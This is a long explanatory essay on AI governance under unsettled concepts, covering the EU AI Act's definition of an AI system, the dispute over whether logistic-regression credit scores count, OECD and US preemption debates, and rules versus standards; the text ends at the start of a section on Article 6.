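# Making governance decisions about AI before the underlying concepts are settled

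## Which concepts are unsettled, and what depends on them

Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) impose duties that depend on what certain terms mean. If a program counts as an "AI system", its maker may have to test and document it. A developer may also have promised stronger safeguards before releasing any model that has a certain "capability". Several of these terms are unsettled concepts, meaning that decisions depend on them but lawyers, engineers and officials still disagree about what they mean, where their boundaries lie or how to measure them. Legislators, regulators and companies have been making those decisions anyway, in quite different ways.

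Many lenders score loan applicants with a program based on logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the present wave of AI. An analyst collects records of past loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted, and a fitting procedure finds a weight for each fact about the borrower, such as income or missed payments. For a new applicant, the program adds up the weighted facts to get a total, z, and converts it into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e^−z). The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classifies AI systems that score people's creditworthiness as "high-risk" and places the heaviest duties short of a ban on their providers. If the program is not an AI system, the Act does not apply to it.

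The European Commission, the EU's executive, has taken both positions. In December 2024 it told member states it considered such techniques to be AI, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act*. Two months later, a dispute between Commission departments over this one technique delayed the official guidance, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*. The final text, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025), puts linear and logistic regression outside the Act. The stated reason is that although these methods can infer, they do not go beyond "basic data processing", as their long-established use suggests.

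The exclusion did not settle whether credit scores based on logistic regression count as AI systems. The same guidelines list supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples how to map inputs to outputs, as a leading AI technique, and logistic regression fits that description. The exclusion also appears in a passage about systems that speed up mathematical optimisation, so a lender cannot be certain that it covers a credit score. The law blog Data Protection Report warned in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) that authorities and courts might not follow the guidelines, which do not bind them. In March 2026 the European Central Bank (2026) was still asking legislators to explicitly exclude regression-based credit scores from the high-risk class. When legislators amended the Act that July, they did not change the definition of an AI system.

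The word matters so much because of how the Act is structured. The Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. A system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs third-party safety checks, such as a lift, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, under headings such as biometrics, education, employment and essential services. Providers of chatbots and some other systems need only disclose that people are dealing with AI. Most other systems carry no such duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the chapter on models since August 2025. The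 high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 for the Annex III uses and from August 2028 for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both high-risk dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to technical standards that the European standards bodies twice failed to deliver on time.

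### Three ways of being unsettled

Everyone involved in the credit-scoring dispute knows how logistic regression works. No experiment would tell them whether it is AI, because the word is vague. Regression is a borderline case, between a chatbot, which is clearly AI, and a paper form, which clearly isn't. New York City had the same problem after 2017, when its council set up a task force on the city's use of "automated decision systems". O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, recounts how a city agency objected that the proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems needed oversight.

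The line between an AI *model* and the *system* around it is blurred in the same way, and criminal liability can depend on it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents without finding a consistent boundary. They discuss AlienChat, a Chinese chat application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers and not with the underlying model, because components they had added led it to produce the material. When a boundary is vague, someone with authority can set one that is a little arbitrary but workable.

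A dispute can also concern the core of a concept. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described this in a 1956 paper, *Essentially Contested Concepts*, with art, democracy and social justice among his examples. On his account, such a concept names something people value that has several parts. Rival users weigh those parts differently, and what counts as an instance can change with circumstances. Each side knows that others reject its use of the word but continues to defend it. Gallie added two conditions to distinguish such disputes from plain confusion. The rivals must all look back to a shared exemplar, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain or improve what the exemplar achieved.

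People disagree about what makes a credit score fair. Some call it fair if a given score means the same probability of default in every group. Others require that borrowers who will repay get the same average score in every group, and that borrowers who will default do too. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that, when groups default at different rates, no score can meet both standards unless it predicts perfectly. More data will not end the disagreement, and an authority that chooses one meaning for a particular law will be taking a side, which gives the losers reasons to reopen the question.

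In the remaining cases, people agree on what a concept means but lack a test for it. For example, the claim that a model could enable a person without training to make a dangerous pathogen is clear enough, but no one is allowed to run the experiment that would settle it. Evaluators instead use written questions and harmless laboratory tasks, then argue about how far the results carry over. In *Pinning Down an Octopus*, Tomić and Štimac (2025) draw a related distinction between conceptual definitions, which establish what a regulator has authority over, and operational ones, which break the subject into parts the regulator can act on. They find that the AI Act has a conceptual definition but largely lacks an operational one. The remedy in these cases is better measurement, or a stand-in until that is available.

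### Four words and their rival meanings

*Capability* can mean what a model usually does when an ordinary user asks. Safety researchers more often mean what someone could get it to do with, for example, better prompts, extra tools or further training. The two differ for a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. Its refusals are good evidence of how it usually behaves, but poor evidence of what a thief with a copy of the model could get it to do.

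The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" in relative terms, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act. The Act does not define capability itself. Whether the term is given a relative or an absolute meaning could decide whether a model keeps its designation as one with systemic risk. Its provider may ask the Commission to reassess the designation after at least six months if new reasons have arisen. The arrival of stronger rivals might be reason enough to lift the designation under the relative meaning, but under an absolute one the Commission would have little reason to lift it if the model had not changed.

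Under the European Commission's guidelines on EU law, a system needs only some independence from human involvement to meet the requirement for *autonomy*. A program that takes typed inputs and produces an output nobody has exactly specified qualifies. In safety work, the word refers to how long and complex a task a system can complete unaided. It can also concern whether a person can override the result, which is one of the factors the Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the high-risk list.

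Suppose a coding agent works alone for a day but cannot release anything until an engineer approves it, while a credit-scoring program turns people down in a fraction of a second with no human watching. The agent is far more autonomous if autonomy is measured by length of task, but the credit-scoring program is more autonomous if it is measured by the absence of human override. A regulator deciding which of the two needs a human supervisor would get opposite answers from these measures. The EU's minimal meaning of autonomy would not help the regulator choose, because it covers both systems.

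Statutes seldom describe machines as *understanding* anything, but they do rely on related concepts. In the behavioural sense, a system understands a subject if it correctly answers a wide enough range of questions about it. A more demanding sense requires the answers to come from an internal model of the subject, so that the system could also handle cases unlike those it has met. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued for a still stricter sense. He imagined a man in a room who follows a rulebook to write flawless replies in Chinese without knowing any Chinese, and concluded that manipulating symbols never amounts to understanding, however good the replies.

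Suppose a hospital has to decide whether a program may summarise patients' notes with no doctor checking. Someone who holds the behavioural meaning would accept a good enough score on a broad enough test. Someone who requires an internal model would still worry about a patient unlike anyone in the test. On Searle's view, no program would qualify just by running its instructions, and the hospital would do better to ask about error rates. The Commission's guidelines also use such words. They exclude software that works without any "learning, reasoning or modelling", and software that adjusts itself but not "in an intelligent way".

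A *risk tier* is a class in a graded scheme that determines which duties or safeguards apply, and people disagree about what should place something in a given tier. The AI Act assigns tiers mostly by use. According to Mondaq's *High-risk AI in financial services*, which summarizes the Commission's later guidelines on the high-risk class, an AI system that scores consumers for a mortgage is high-risk and one used solely for pricing is not, although pricing life and health insurance is high-risk. For general-purpose models, the Act assigns tiers by capability. A third approach follows the ordinary idea of risk, which the Act itself defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Tomić and Štimac point out that regulators who call themselves risk-based have traditionally sent inspectors where this risk is highest, and they doubt that the Act's fixed categories are risk-based in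 the same sense.

The European Central Bank wants the technique to be considered as well. It argues that a regression has a small, stable set of parameters whose influence anyone can check with standard tools, so it lacks the opacity that the high-risk duties address. It adds that banking supervisors already watch regressions closely. This is a fair argument about opacity but a weaker one about harm. In 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled exams, British regulators used decades-old statistical methods to assign school grades. O'Shaughnessy recalls that the outcry over bias led senior civil servants to resign.

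Sorting by use creates its own problem, which the bank also raised. The models a lender uses to calculate its capital requirements are not classed as high-risk. Yet banking law requires them to play an essential part in approving loans, where they are closely linked to credit scores, which are classed as high-risk. Two supervisors may therefore give a lender conflicting instructions about nearly the same model.

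### The instruments

Lawyers call a requirement a rule if its content is fixed in advance, as with a speed limit, and a standard if someone decides its content when a case comes up, as with "reasonable care". The AI Act contains many of both. Its dates and lists are rules, while the requirement that a high-risk system's remaining risk be "acceptable" is a standard.

The other instruments differ mainly in how firmly they bind and who can change them afterwards. A *statutory definition* binds everyone, courts interpret it, and only the legislature can rewrite it, so it can age badly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) influential 2019 definition mentioned predictions, recommendations and decisions. It arguably left out programs that generate text and images, and the EU's drafters had to add "content". A *numerical threshold* imposes a duty once a measured quantity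 reaches a set number. The AI Act uses 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic used to train a model. The Act pairs this threshold with a *rebuttable presumption*, a legal conclusion that holds unless the party concerned shows otherwise. It presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, and the provider has to argue that the model lacks them.

A *non-binding guideline* explains how an authority reads the law. The Commission can revise one whenever it likes, and in *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* it promised to update its guidance on AI systems as new questions arise. But only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading. A *delegated act* is binding. The legislature lets the Commission use one to change specified parts of a law, and Parliament or the member states' governments can object. Under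 the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the Commission may use a delegated act to add a use to the high-risk list if the use belongs to an area already on the list and its risk is at least equal to that of the listed uses. Adding a new area requires the legislature to amend the law.

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking levels of model capability or risk to safeguards. Typically, the developer describes a dangerous ability, says how it will test for it, and commits to tighter security or limits on release once a model reaches the capability threshold. These documents began as voluntary promises, and the EU now builds on them. Developers of models with systemic risk may rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their legal duties, and the code requires them to have a "Safety and Security Framework". The code's wording also needs interpreting, and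 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a report on how to read just one of its commitments, which covers who inside a company oversees, owns, monitors and checks each risk.

### Five ways to decide anyway

People who accept that these concepts are unsettled propose five different responses. Some would agree on terms first, since nobody can consistently follow or enforce a rule whose key term is unclear. Others would leave legal terms open and trust regulators and courts to define them case by case. A third group would use a measurable proxy, such as training compute, for the property that matters. Many AI developers favour conditional thresholds that they write themselves, arguing that they know their models best. Others would design rules that avoid the disputed word, for instance by making whoever causes a harm pay for it, whether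 or not the program involved was "AI".

People disagree on three questions. The first is whether it is worse to act too early, and lock a bad definition into law, or too late, when the harm has happened or an industry has grown up around the gap in the law. The second is whether provisional legal concepts get corrected once people know more or stay as they are. The third is who should define the terms in the meantime: legislators, courts, regulators, standards bodies or AI companies.

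## The case for agreeing on terms before making rules

People who want terms settled first usually start from fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out in advance whether a law covers them. American courts can strike down a criminal statute as void for vagueness if ordinary people would have to guess at its meaning, although they tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses. EU courts apply a similar principle of legal certainty. The lender with the logistic-regression credit score can fairly complain under either principle. Once the high-risk rules apply, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover if it wrongly decides that its program is not an AI system. If it wrongly decides that the program is one, it pays for tests and paperwork that no law required.

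Sun and colleagues propose a drafting test based on fair notice. An official without technical training should be able to tell from the text alone whether a product falls under a definition, and each part of the definition should match something the official can observe or find in a document. For example, an inspector can ask for records of a training process but not for records of "intelligence". Sun and colleagues would put only the outer boundary in the statute and leave finer matters, such as risk tiers, to secondary rules that are easier to change.

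Enforcement is another reason to agree on terms first, because a regulator cannot inspect or fine what it cannot identify. Tomić and Štimac draw on older public policy research to argue that policies fail more often because officials defined the problem badly than because they chose the wrong goals or tools. They compare AI to an octopus, which changes colour and shape but always has three hearts and eight limbs. They would define AI by the parts they think every AI product has: a decision model, data and an interface. Under those headings they list nine issues that regulators could divide among themselves.

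Supporters can also point to Canada, where the government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 to regulate "high-impact systems" but left the meaning of that phrase to later regulations. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) counts this gap among the reasons the bill stalled. There were other reasons too. The government offered a list of high-impact uses in late 2023, but the bill still died more than a year later, when the parliamentary session ended.

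### Definitions first, or rules later

Most scholars who make these arguments do not want lawmakers to stop. Sun and colleagues propose definitions that the European Commission could adopt as guidance without changing the AI Act. Tomić and Štimac would accept either guidance or an amendment. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, think tighter shared definitions would do more to align countries' rules than any single new law. They present this as "a judgment about sequencing" rather than a finding. They also argue that governments can close gaps in their own rules before countries agree on which capabilities to ban.

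Luccioni and LaCroix go further, arguing that "AI" may name no unified class of technologies and that, if so, policy meant to govern "AI" will necessarily fail. They would apply existing law to AI products and write narrow statutes about particular tools. "Necessarily" is too strong. EU toy-safety law covers both teddy bears and chemistry sets, which have little in common except that children play with them, and inspectors still manage to enforce it. Things grouped in a legal category need a common reason for being regulated more than they need a common nature.

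Postponing rules is a separate proposal, made mainly by American supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that clause. Republicans tried again in November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

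The proposals have since become narrower. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill with a three-year freeze on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The freeze would cover laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In exchange, leading developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

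By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, though a federal standard could follow.

Only some of the arguments for a moratorium concern unsettled terms. Advocates say that models cross state lines, so Congress should regulate them, and that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies competing with Chinese ones. They also say that each state will define AI, developers and harm in its own way, and that a small company could not afford to work out its legal position in every state. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for a "learning period" in which lawmakers hold off until they understand the technology better.

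A moratorium on AI laws also has to define AI. The 2025 House text would have frozen state rules on "automated decision systems", which it defined to include processes derived from statistical modelling or data analytics that produce a score to influence a human decision. A credit score based on logistic regression fits that definition. A state with an old lending law would have had to work out whether the freeze applied to that law, so legislatures would have faced the same fair-notice problem as lenders.

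The 2026 House draft depends on a distinction between developing AI and using it. If a state told a hospital's supplier to retrain a biased model, lawyers could argue for years over whether that was a rule about development. The Senate draft would replace state laws with a duty of care, which is itself open to interpretation. A three-year freeze would expire even if no one had agreed on the terms by then.

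### How the OECD's wording spread

The argument about copying has better evidence than the others. Sun and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. Only 37 of the 896 papers contained usable definitions, and the official documents added over 80 more. Across both sets, they counted 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of a model, with some double counting, and then traced which sources had borrowed their definitions from others.

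Most of the official definitions traced back to the OECD, and from there to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The textbook describes agents, which take in information about their surroundings and choose actions. Some agents contain a model of the world that only makes predictions. In a self-driving car, the world model might predict that a cyclist will turn left, and another part of the software decides to brake.

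In 2019 the OECD used "model" for a representation of the environment and "operational logic" for the step from sensor readings to actions. In 2022 it merged the two to simplify its framework. Its new diagram had "AI model" where "operational logic" had been, but the text still defined a model as a representation. By 2024 the OECD had to account for systems that learn by trial and error and have no world model, so it extended "model" again to cover the function that picks the action. The part of the car that predicts the cyclist and the part that brakes could then both be called the model. Sun and colleagues found five senses of "AI model" in the 2024 document alone.

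The 2019 scheme's description of an AI system also had a gap. It said that a system consists of sensors, operational logic and actuators, where actuators are the parts that act on the world. Under a strict reading, a credit-scoring program is not an AI system because it has no actuator. The OECD's diagram avoided this problem by allowing a human to be the actuator, which makes the bank clerk who refuses the loan part of the system.

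This vocabulary spread to standards and legislation. The international standards body ISO cited the OECD's work in its 2022 terminology standard, and the US standards agency, NIST, adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD and ISO. The AI Act's drafters moved towards the OECD's wording while the OECD was revising it, partly to suit them. As a result, the Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models without defining an AI model, and relies on concepts from an organisation that had expressly declined to deal with liability.

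The review supports the claim that definitions spread, at least among English-language documents, which came mostly from Europe and other OECD members. It is weaker evidence that early definitions do lasting damage, because a correction spread through the same network as the confusion about models. After EU drafters added "content" to the 2019 wording, the OECD added it to its own definition.

### Where a model ends and a system begins

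Sun and colleagues propose their own line between a model and a system. For today's neural networks, they define a model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture (the exact computation that uses them). A system is one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and any configuration and other components that connect them. They classify a component by asking whether it is part of the product and whether it consists of trained parameters.

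Suppose a small firm sells a contract-checking tool, which it advertises as "our contract model". The firm downloaded a language model and attached an adapter, a small set of extra weights that it trained on contracts. It also wrote standing instructions, connected a database of past contracts, and added a filter that blocks advice on criminal law. Under the proposed distinction between model and system, the downloaded weights and the adapter are the model, whatever the firm calls its product. The adapter counts as part of the model because it consists of trained parameters and cannot work alone. The instructions and the database belong only to the system.

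The filter is harder to classify. If it is a list of banned words, it belongs to the system. If the firm trained it, it has its own parameters, and Sun and colleagues say it may count as part of the model. Elsewhere they treat output filters as system components without that qualification. They also say that parts form one model only if none can do the job alone, which suggests that a trained filter is a second, separate model. An official working only from the text of the definition could defend any of these three answers.

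The question that could cost the firm more is whether the adapter makes it the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties. Under the definition, the firm has changed the model, but the definition doesn't settle whether the change is large enough to make the firm a provider. EU guidelines suggest a cut-off of one third of the original training compute, and an adapter would normally use far less. Sun and colleagues point out that a little further training can remove a model's safeguards, while a much larger update may change its behaviour less. They concede that their boundaries may look arbitrary and expect them to last perhaps five to ten years.

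A clear line between "model" and "system" would be useful because AI companies do not use these words consistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and has called the equivalent documents "system cards" since GPT-4. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filters in the product around the model. A regulator who receives both kinds of document needs a way to tell whether a safety test covered the model alone or also the product around it.

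### Twenty jurisdictions and fifty-two definitions

Schwab and colleagues looked at how often rules define what they regulate. They chose twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models, including the EU, Brazil, Japan and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

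They found 101 relevant instruments, from statutes to national strategies, and 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a close equivalent. Seventeen jurisdictions had at least one definition, and Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had none. But 59 of the instruments, or 58 percent, contained provisions on such AI without defining it. Fifteen of the 20 binding instruments lacked a definition, compared with just over half of the guidance, strategies and other non-binding documents.

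The definitions differ in what they cover. Twenty-seven define "generative AI" and only eight define "general-purpose AI". More than two thirds omit the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what "general-purpose" means. Singapore's framework defines generative AI by its output, so it covers a small tool that only makes pictures but would exclude a broadly capable model that generated no content. Half of the definitions describe a model and only four describe a system in the EU's sense. Many of the others don't specify which they mean, so it is unclear whether a duty falls on the developer or on a company that builds on its work. Only the EU and South Korea also use a compute threshold, and Korea's is higher.

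The 58 percent figure is easy to misread because the survey included instruments that either define general-purpose AI or address a danger that Schwab and colleagues associate with it, such as loss of control or realistic fakes. Many rules that address a specific danger may not need the definition. For example, the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026, one of the 15 binding instruments without one, targets AI models that generate child sexual abuse material, and a prosecutor can identify those models by their output.

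Missing definitions look more serious in the rules on reporting incidents. Singapore's framework recommends that developers report incidents above a threshold of importance but does not define that threshold. A company cannot know when an incident has crossed it, and an official could not show that one had. The missing definition here, though, is of a reportable incident, and even a perfect definition of general-purpose AI would not supply it.

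Neither study shows that a missing definition has caused harm. Schwab and colleagues coded what documents require, and they say they did not observe what happens in practice. Their interviews suggest that practice can differ a great deal from what the documents require. One expert said that Japanese companies understand a ministry's guidance as an instruction to obey, although it creates no legal duty. Another described a recommendation from Chile's consumer agency that companies at first resisted, though chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now tell customers that they are AI.

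Sun and colleagues come closest to a case of harm with Clearview AI, which built a facial-recognition service from billions of photographs scraped from the web. A US settlement restricted access to its database of faceprints, the numerical descriptions it uses to match faces, but left it free to sell the algorithm. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the faceprints as personal data and stopped the service. Sun and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, although the outcomes also resemble a dispute over what counts as part of the model. They accept that their definitions would not settle whether a faceprint is biometric data. Neither study looked for more convincing evidence, such as a prosecution that collapsed over a definition or lenders that withdrew a useful product because they could not tell whether the law covered it.

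### What agreement in advance cannot supply

Critics reply that some concepts become clear only when people apply them. AlienChat's developers argued in their defence that the language model they had used could already write obscene text. The Shanghai court that convicted them pointed to their changes to the standing instructions and safety settings. Sun and colleagues say their definitions would have led to the same result. The court reached that result without the definitions, by asking who had changed what, and it had actual facts to consider where a drafting committee would have had to imagine them.

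Early agreement can also entrench the wrong idea. Before 2021, definitions of AI models mostly described statistical tools for particular tasks, because most models were such tools. If experts had agreed on a definition in 2020, it would probably have covered spam filters but missed the general-purpose models that now worry regulators most. Tomić and Štimac, who also want better definitions, describe defining a problem as a repeated process in which policymakers start with a rough version and revise it as its faults appear. On their account, a poor first definition is a normal stage, provided that someone revises it.

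Luccioni and LaCroix offer the Montreal Protocol as a model for rules that change with knowledge. Governments adopted it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer while the science of the damage was still uncertain, and they amended it for decades on the advice of expert panels. But the treaty listed the restricted chemicals one by one, and any competent laboratory could identify them. Supporters of defining terms first could therefore fairly claim the treaty as their own example also, since governments could say what they were restricting before they fully understood the harm.

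The case for agreeing on terms first is weakest where the dispute is about values. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that calling software "AI" gives it prestige and suggests intelligence and authority. People who argue over what deserves the name are therefore partly arguing over how much credit or trust to give. Terms such as "fair" and "acceptable risk" are more openly about values, and more research will not settle what they mean, as the competing definitions of a fair credit score show.

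Supporters can answer that a law needs only a working definition, which a legislature can adopt while philosophers continue to disagree. This is a good answer, and such a definition gives people fair notice of what the law covers. But it drops the requirement that agreement come before rules, because the legislature settles the meaning for legal purposes by voting. If lawmakers wait for consensus instead, anyone who benefits from having no rule can prolong the wait by continuing to disagree, even if the delay harms everyone else.

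## The case for open legal terms, tested on the EU AI Act

Supporters of open legal terms see no reason to wait for consensus. They would have a legislature vote on words that most members can accept, define those words only in part, and leave officials and judges to settle borderline cases as they come up. On this view, when the EU passed the AI Act in 2024, it could leave the question of whether logistic regression is AI to an official or judge looking at a real lender's program. The theory comes from three legal scholars, none of whom had AI in mind.

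### Why a legislature might leave a term open

The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but less clearly a child's electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of general words "open texture" and gave two reasons for it. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts. Their aim is also unsettled, because they did not foresee the toy car and so never decided how much of the park's quiet to give up for a child's enjoyment. A judge who gets the case has to make that choice, because the meaning of "vehicle" does not settle it.

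Hart thought people also need rules they can apply to themselves without first asking an official, so he did not want legislators to leave everything open. For industries that vary too much for a single rule, he described an arrangement in which the legislature requires employers to provide safe systems of work, an agency spells out what that means in each industry, and penalties can wait until it has done so. The AI Act relies on a similar arrangement, with technical standards and Commission guidelines supplying the detail.

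In his 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein added the political argument that people who disagree about fundamentals can often agree on a particular result. A consumer advocate may want checks on credit scoring because lenders turn people down unfairly, and a civil libertarian may want them because scoring invades privacy. Both can vote to list credit scoring as a high-risk use without persuading each other. Sunstein thought such agreements save time, show respect for opponents and leave room for people to change their minds.

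He distinguished them from agreements in which people accept an abstract phrase, such as a constitutional promise of equality, but disagree about what it covers. The AI Act contains both kinds. Legislators agreed on a list of high-risk uses without sharing a theory of risk. They also agreed on an abstract definition of an AI system, which only postpones the argument about which particular systems it covers.

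In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, a Harvard lawyer and economist, examined when it is worth the money to postpone deciding what a law requires. He argued that a rule costs more to write, because someone has to investigate the subject and settle the content in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because each firm has to pay for advice and each official has to work out an answer. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question will arise.

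Suppose, with invented figures, that a precise test for "AI system" would cost €6 million more to write than a vague one. Under the vague test, a firm and its regulator together spend €4,000 on classifying a system, and under the precise test they spend €1,000. The precise test repays its cost when

N × (4,000 − 1,000) > 6,000,000,

which means after N = 2,000 systems. With 500 systems it loses €4.5 million, and with 10,000 it saves €24 million. The count starts again whenever the test goes out of date. If firms classify 1,000 systems a year and technology overtakes the test after eighteen months, it never breaks even.

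Errors can change the result more than drafting costs do. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study of German startups, quotes an estimate prepared for the Commission that a firm of 50 people would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year making one product comply with the Act. If the precise test wrongly covered one more system in every hundred than the vague test did, at a cost of about €250,000 each, the average loss would be €2,500 per system. The saving per system would shrink to €500, and the precise test would have to be applied to 12,000 systems to pay for itself.

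Kaplow's reasoning implies that the EU should have been most precise about the question firms ask most often, and "is this an AI system?" arises for any program that might fall under the Act. But the answer is usually easy and often makes no difference. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, and a firm can first check whether its program has a regulated use. Classification takes much effort only when a program with a regulated use relies on a borderline technique, and nobody seems to have counted how many do.

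Supporters of open terms also argue that precise tests invite evasion. If the Act covered only neural networks, a lender could switch to another technique that is just as opaque. The Commission's 2021 proposal did define AI more precisely, with an annex of techniques that included "statistical approaches", which clearly covers logistic regression. Critics objected that the list would cover a lot of ordinary software, and legislators dropped it.

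### The seven elements of an AI system

The European Commission's guidelines, first published in February 2025 and issued in final form that July, split the Act's definition into seven elements. The table applies each element to the lender's logistic regression credit score.

| Element | The Commission's reading | The credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software | Yes |
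| Autonomy | Produces an output that no person has exactly specified | Yes |
| Adaptiveness | Optional: the system may keep learning in use, but need not | Not needed |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit; minimising a cost function counts | Yes, it minimises error on past loans |
| Inference | Developers built it with machine learning or encoded expert knowledge | Yes, it learned from labelled loans |
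| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes, a probability of default |
| Influence on surroundings | Affects physical objects or digital environments | Yes, people get or lose loans |

Most of these elements exclude almost nothing. An ordinary payroll program runs on a machine, has an objective, produces an output and affects its surroundings. The Commission writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", because a system's capacity to infer is what makes it autonomous. A system fails the autonomy test only if people operate it by hand throughout. Any system that infers will therefore pass, so autonomy adds nothing as a separate test.

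Whether a system counts as AI then depends on inference. In a broad sense, a pocket calculator infers an output from an input, so the Commission needed a narrower meaning. It notes that the Act covers systems that infer *how to* generate outputs, and reads this as referring to how developers build them. This includes machine learning and older systems that reason from knowledge experts have encoded, but not software that only carries out rules written by people.

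Suppose one lender's loan officers chose the weights for a credit score from experience, and another lender arrived at the same weights by fitting them to past loans. The two programs would give every applicant the same score, but on this reading only the second would meet the inference test. Treating them differently is defensible if the aim is to regulate how systems are developed, since a fitted score can absorb biases from its data without anyone noticing. It is harder to defend to an applicant whom both lenders would refuse.

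### The exclusions

The credit score meets all seven elements, which alone would make it an AI system. But the European Commission also excludes four groups of software: systems that improve mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics (practical shortcuts for finding a good-enough answer) and simple prediction. It accepts that some of these systems can infer "in a narrow manner", but argues that they fall outside the definition because of their "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their ...".

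This wording turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree but sets no threshold. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, point out that the Commission never defines "limited capacity". The phrase about adjusting output autonomously is also unclear. If it means learning in use, it requires something the definition makes optional. If it only means giving different outputs for different inputs, a logistic regression does that for every applicant.

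The examples don't always fit the categories either. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, but excludes a chess program that searches possible moves and scores the positions with a fixed formula. It counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI but later calls certain medical expert systems "non-AI", so a developer of such a system could quote the guidelines to support either classification.

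Logistic regression has the same problem in several places. The Commission excluded it as "basic data processing", but the guidelines describe such processing as involving no learning at any stage, and the credit score was learned from past loans. The exclusion for simple prediction covers programs such as those that always forecast the historical average. A credit score that only predicted the average default rate would be useless, because it would give every applicant the same number.

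Critics' doubts about credit scoring come from the sentence that excludes systems that "accelerate and approximate" established optimisation methods and gives regression as an example. Strictly, logistic regression is a statistical model that people fit using an optimisation method. The Commission may have used the term loosely and meant to exclude regression itself, or it may have excluded only software that makes regression run faster.

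The Commission also relied on how long people have used regression. A method's age is easy to check, and it gives a lender using a thirty-year-old method some certainty. But age is a poor guide to harm, and every technique gets older. Researchers were training simple neural networks in the 1950s, so a test based on age needs some further principle to keep them covered by the Act.

A judge who followed Hart would ask what the legislators were trying to do. They listed credit scoring as a high-risk use when regression was already a standard way to do it, which suggests that they wanted to cover regression. They also wrote in the Act's preamble that the definition of AI should not extend to "simpler traditional software systems". The argument for covering regression seems stronger, because the preamble contrasts AI with software that follows human-written rules, and a regression's weights are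 fitted to data. Still, a lender that relied on the European Commission's guidelines would have a respectable defence, although the Commission itself warns that the question can't be settled automatically and that each system needs its own assessment.

### High-risk under Article 6

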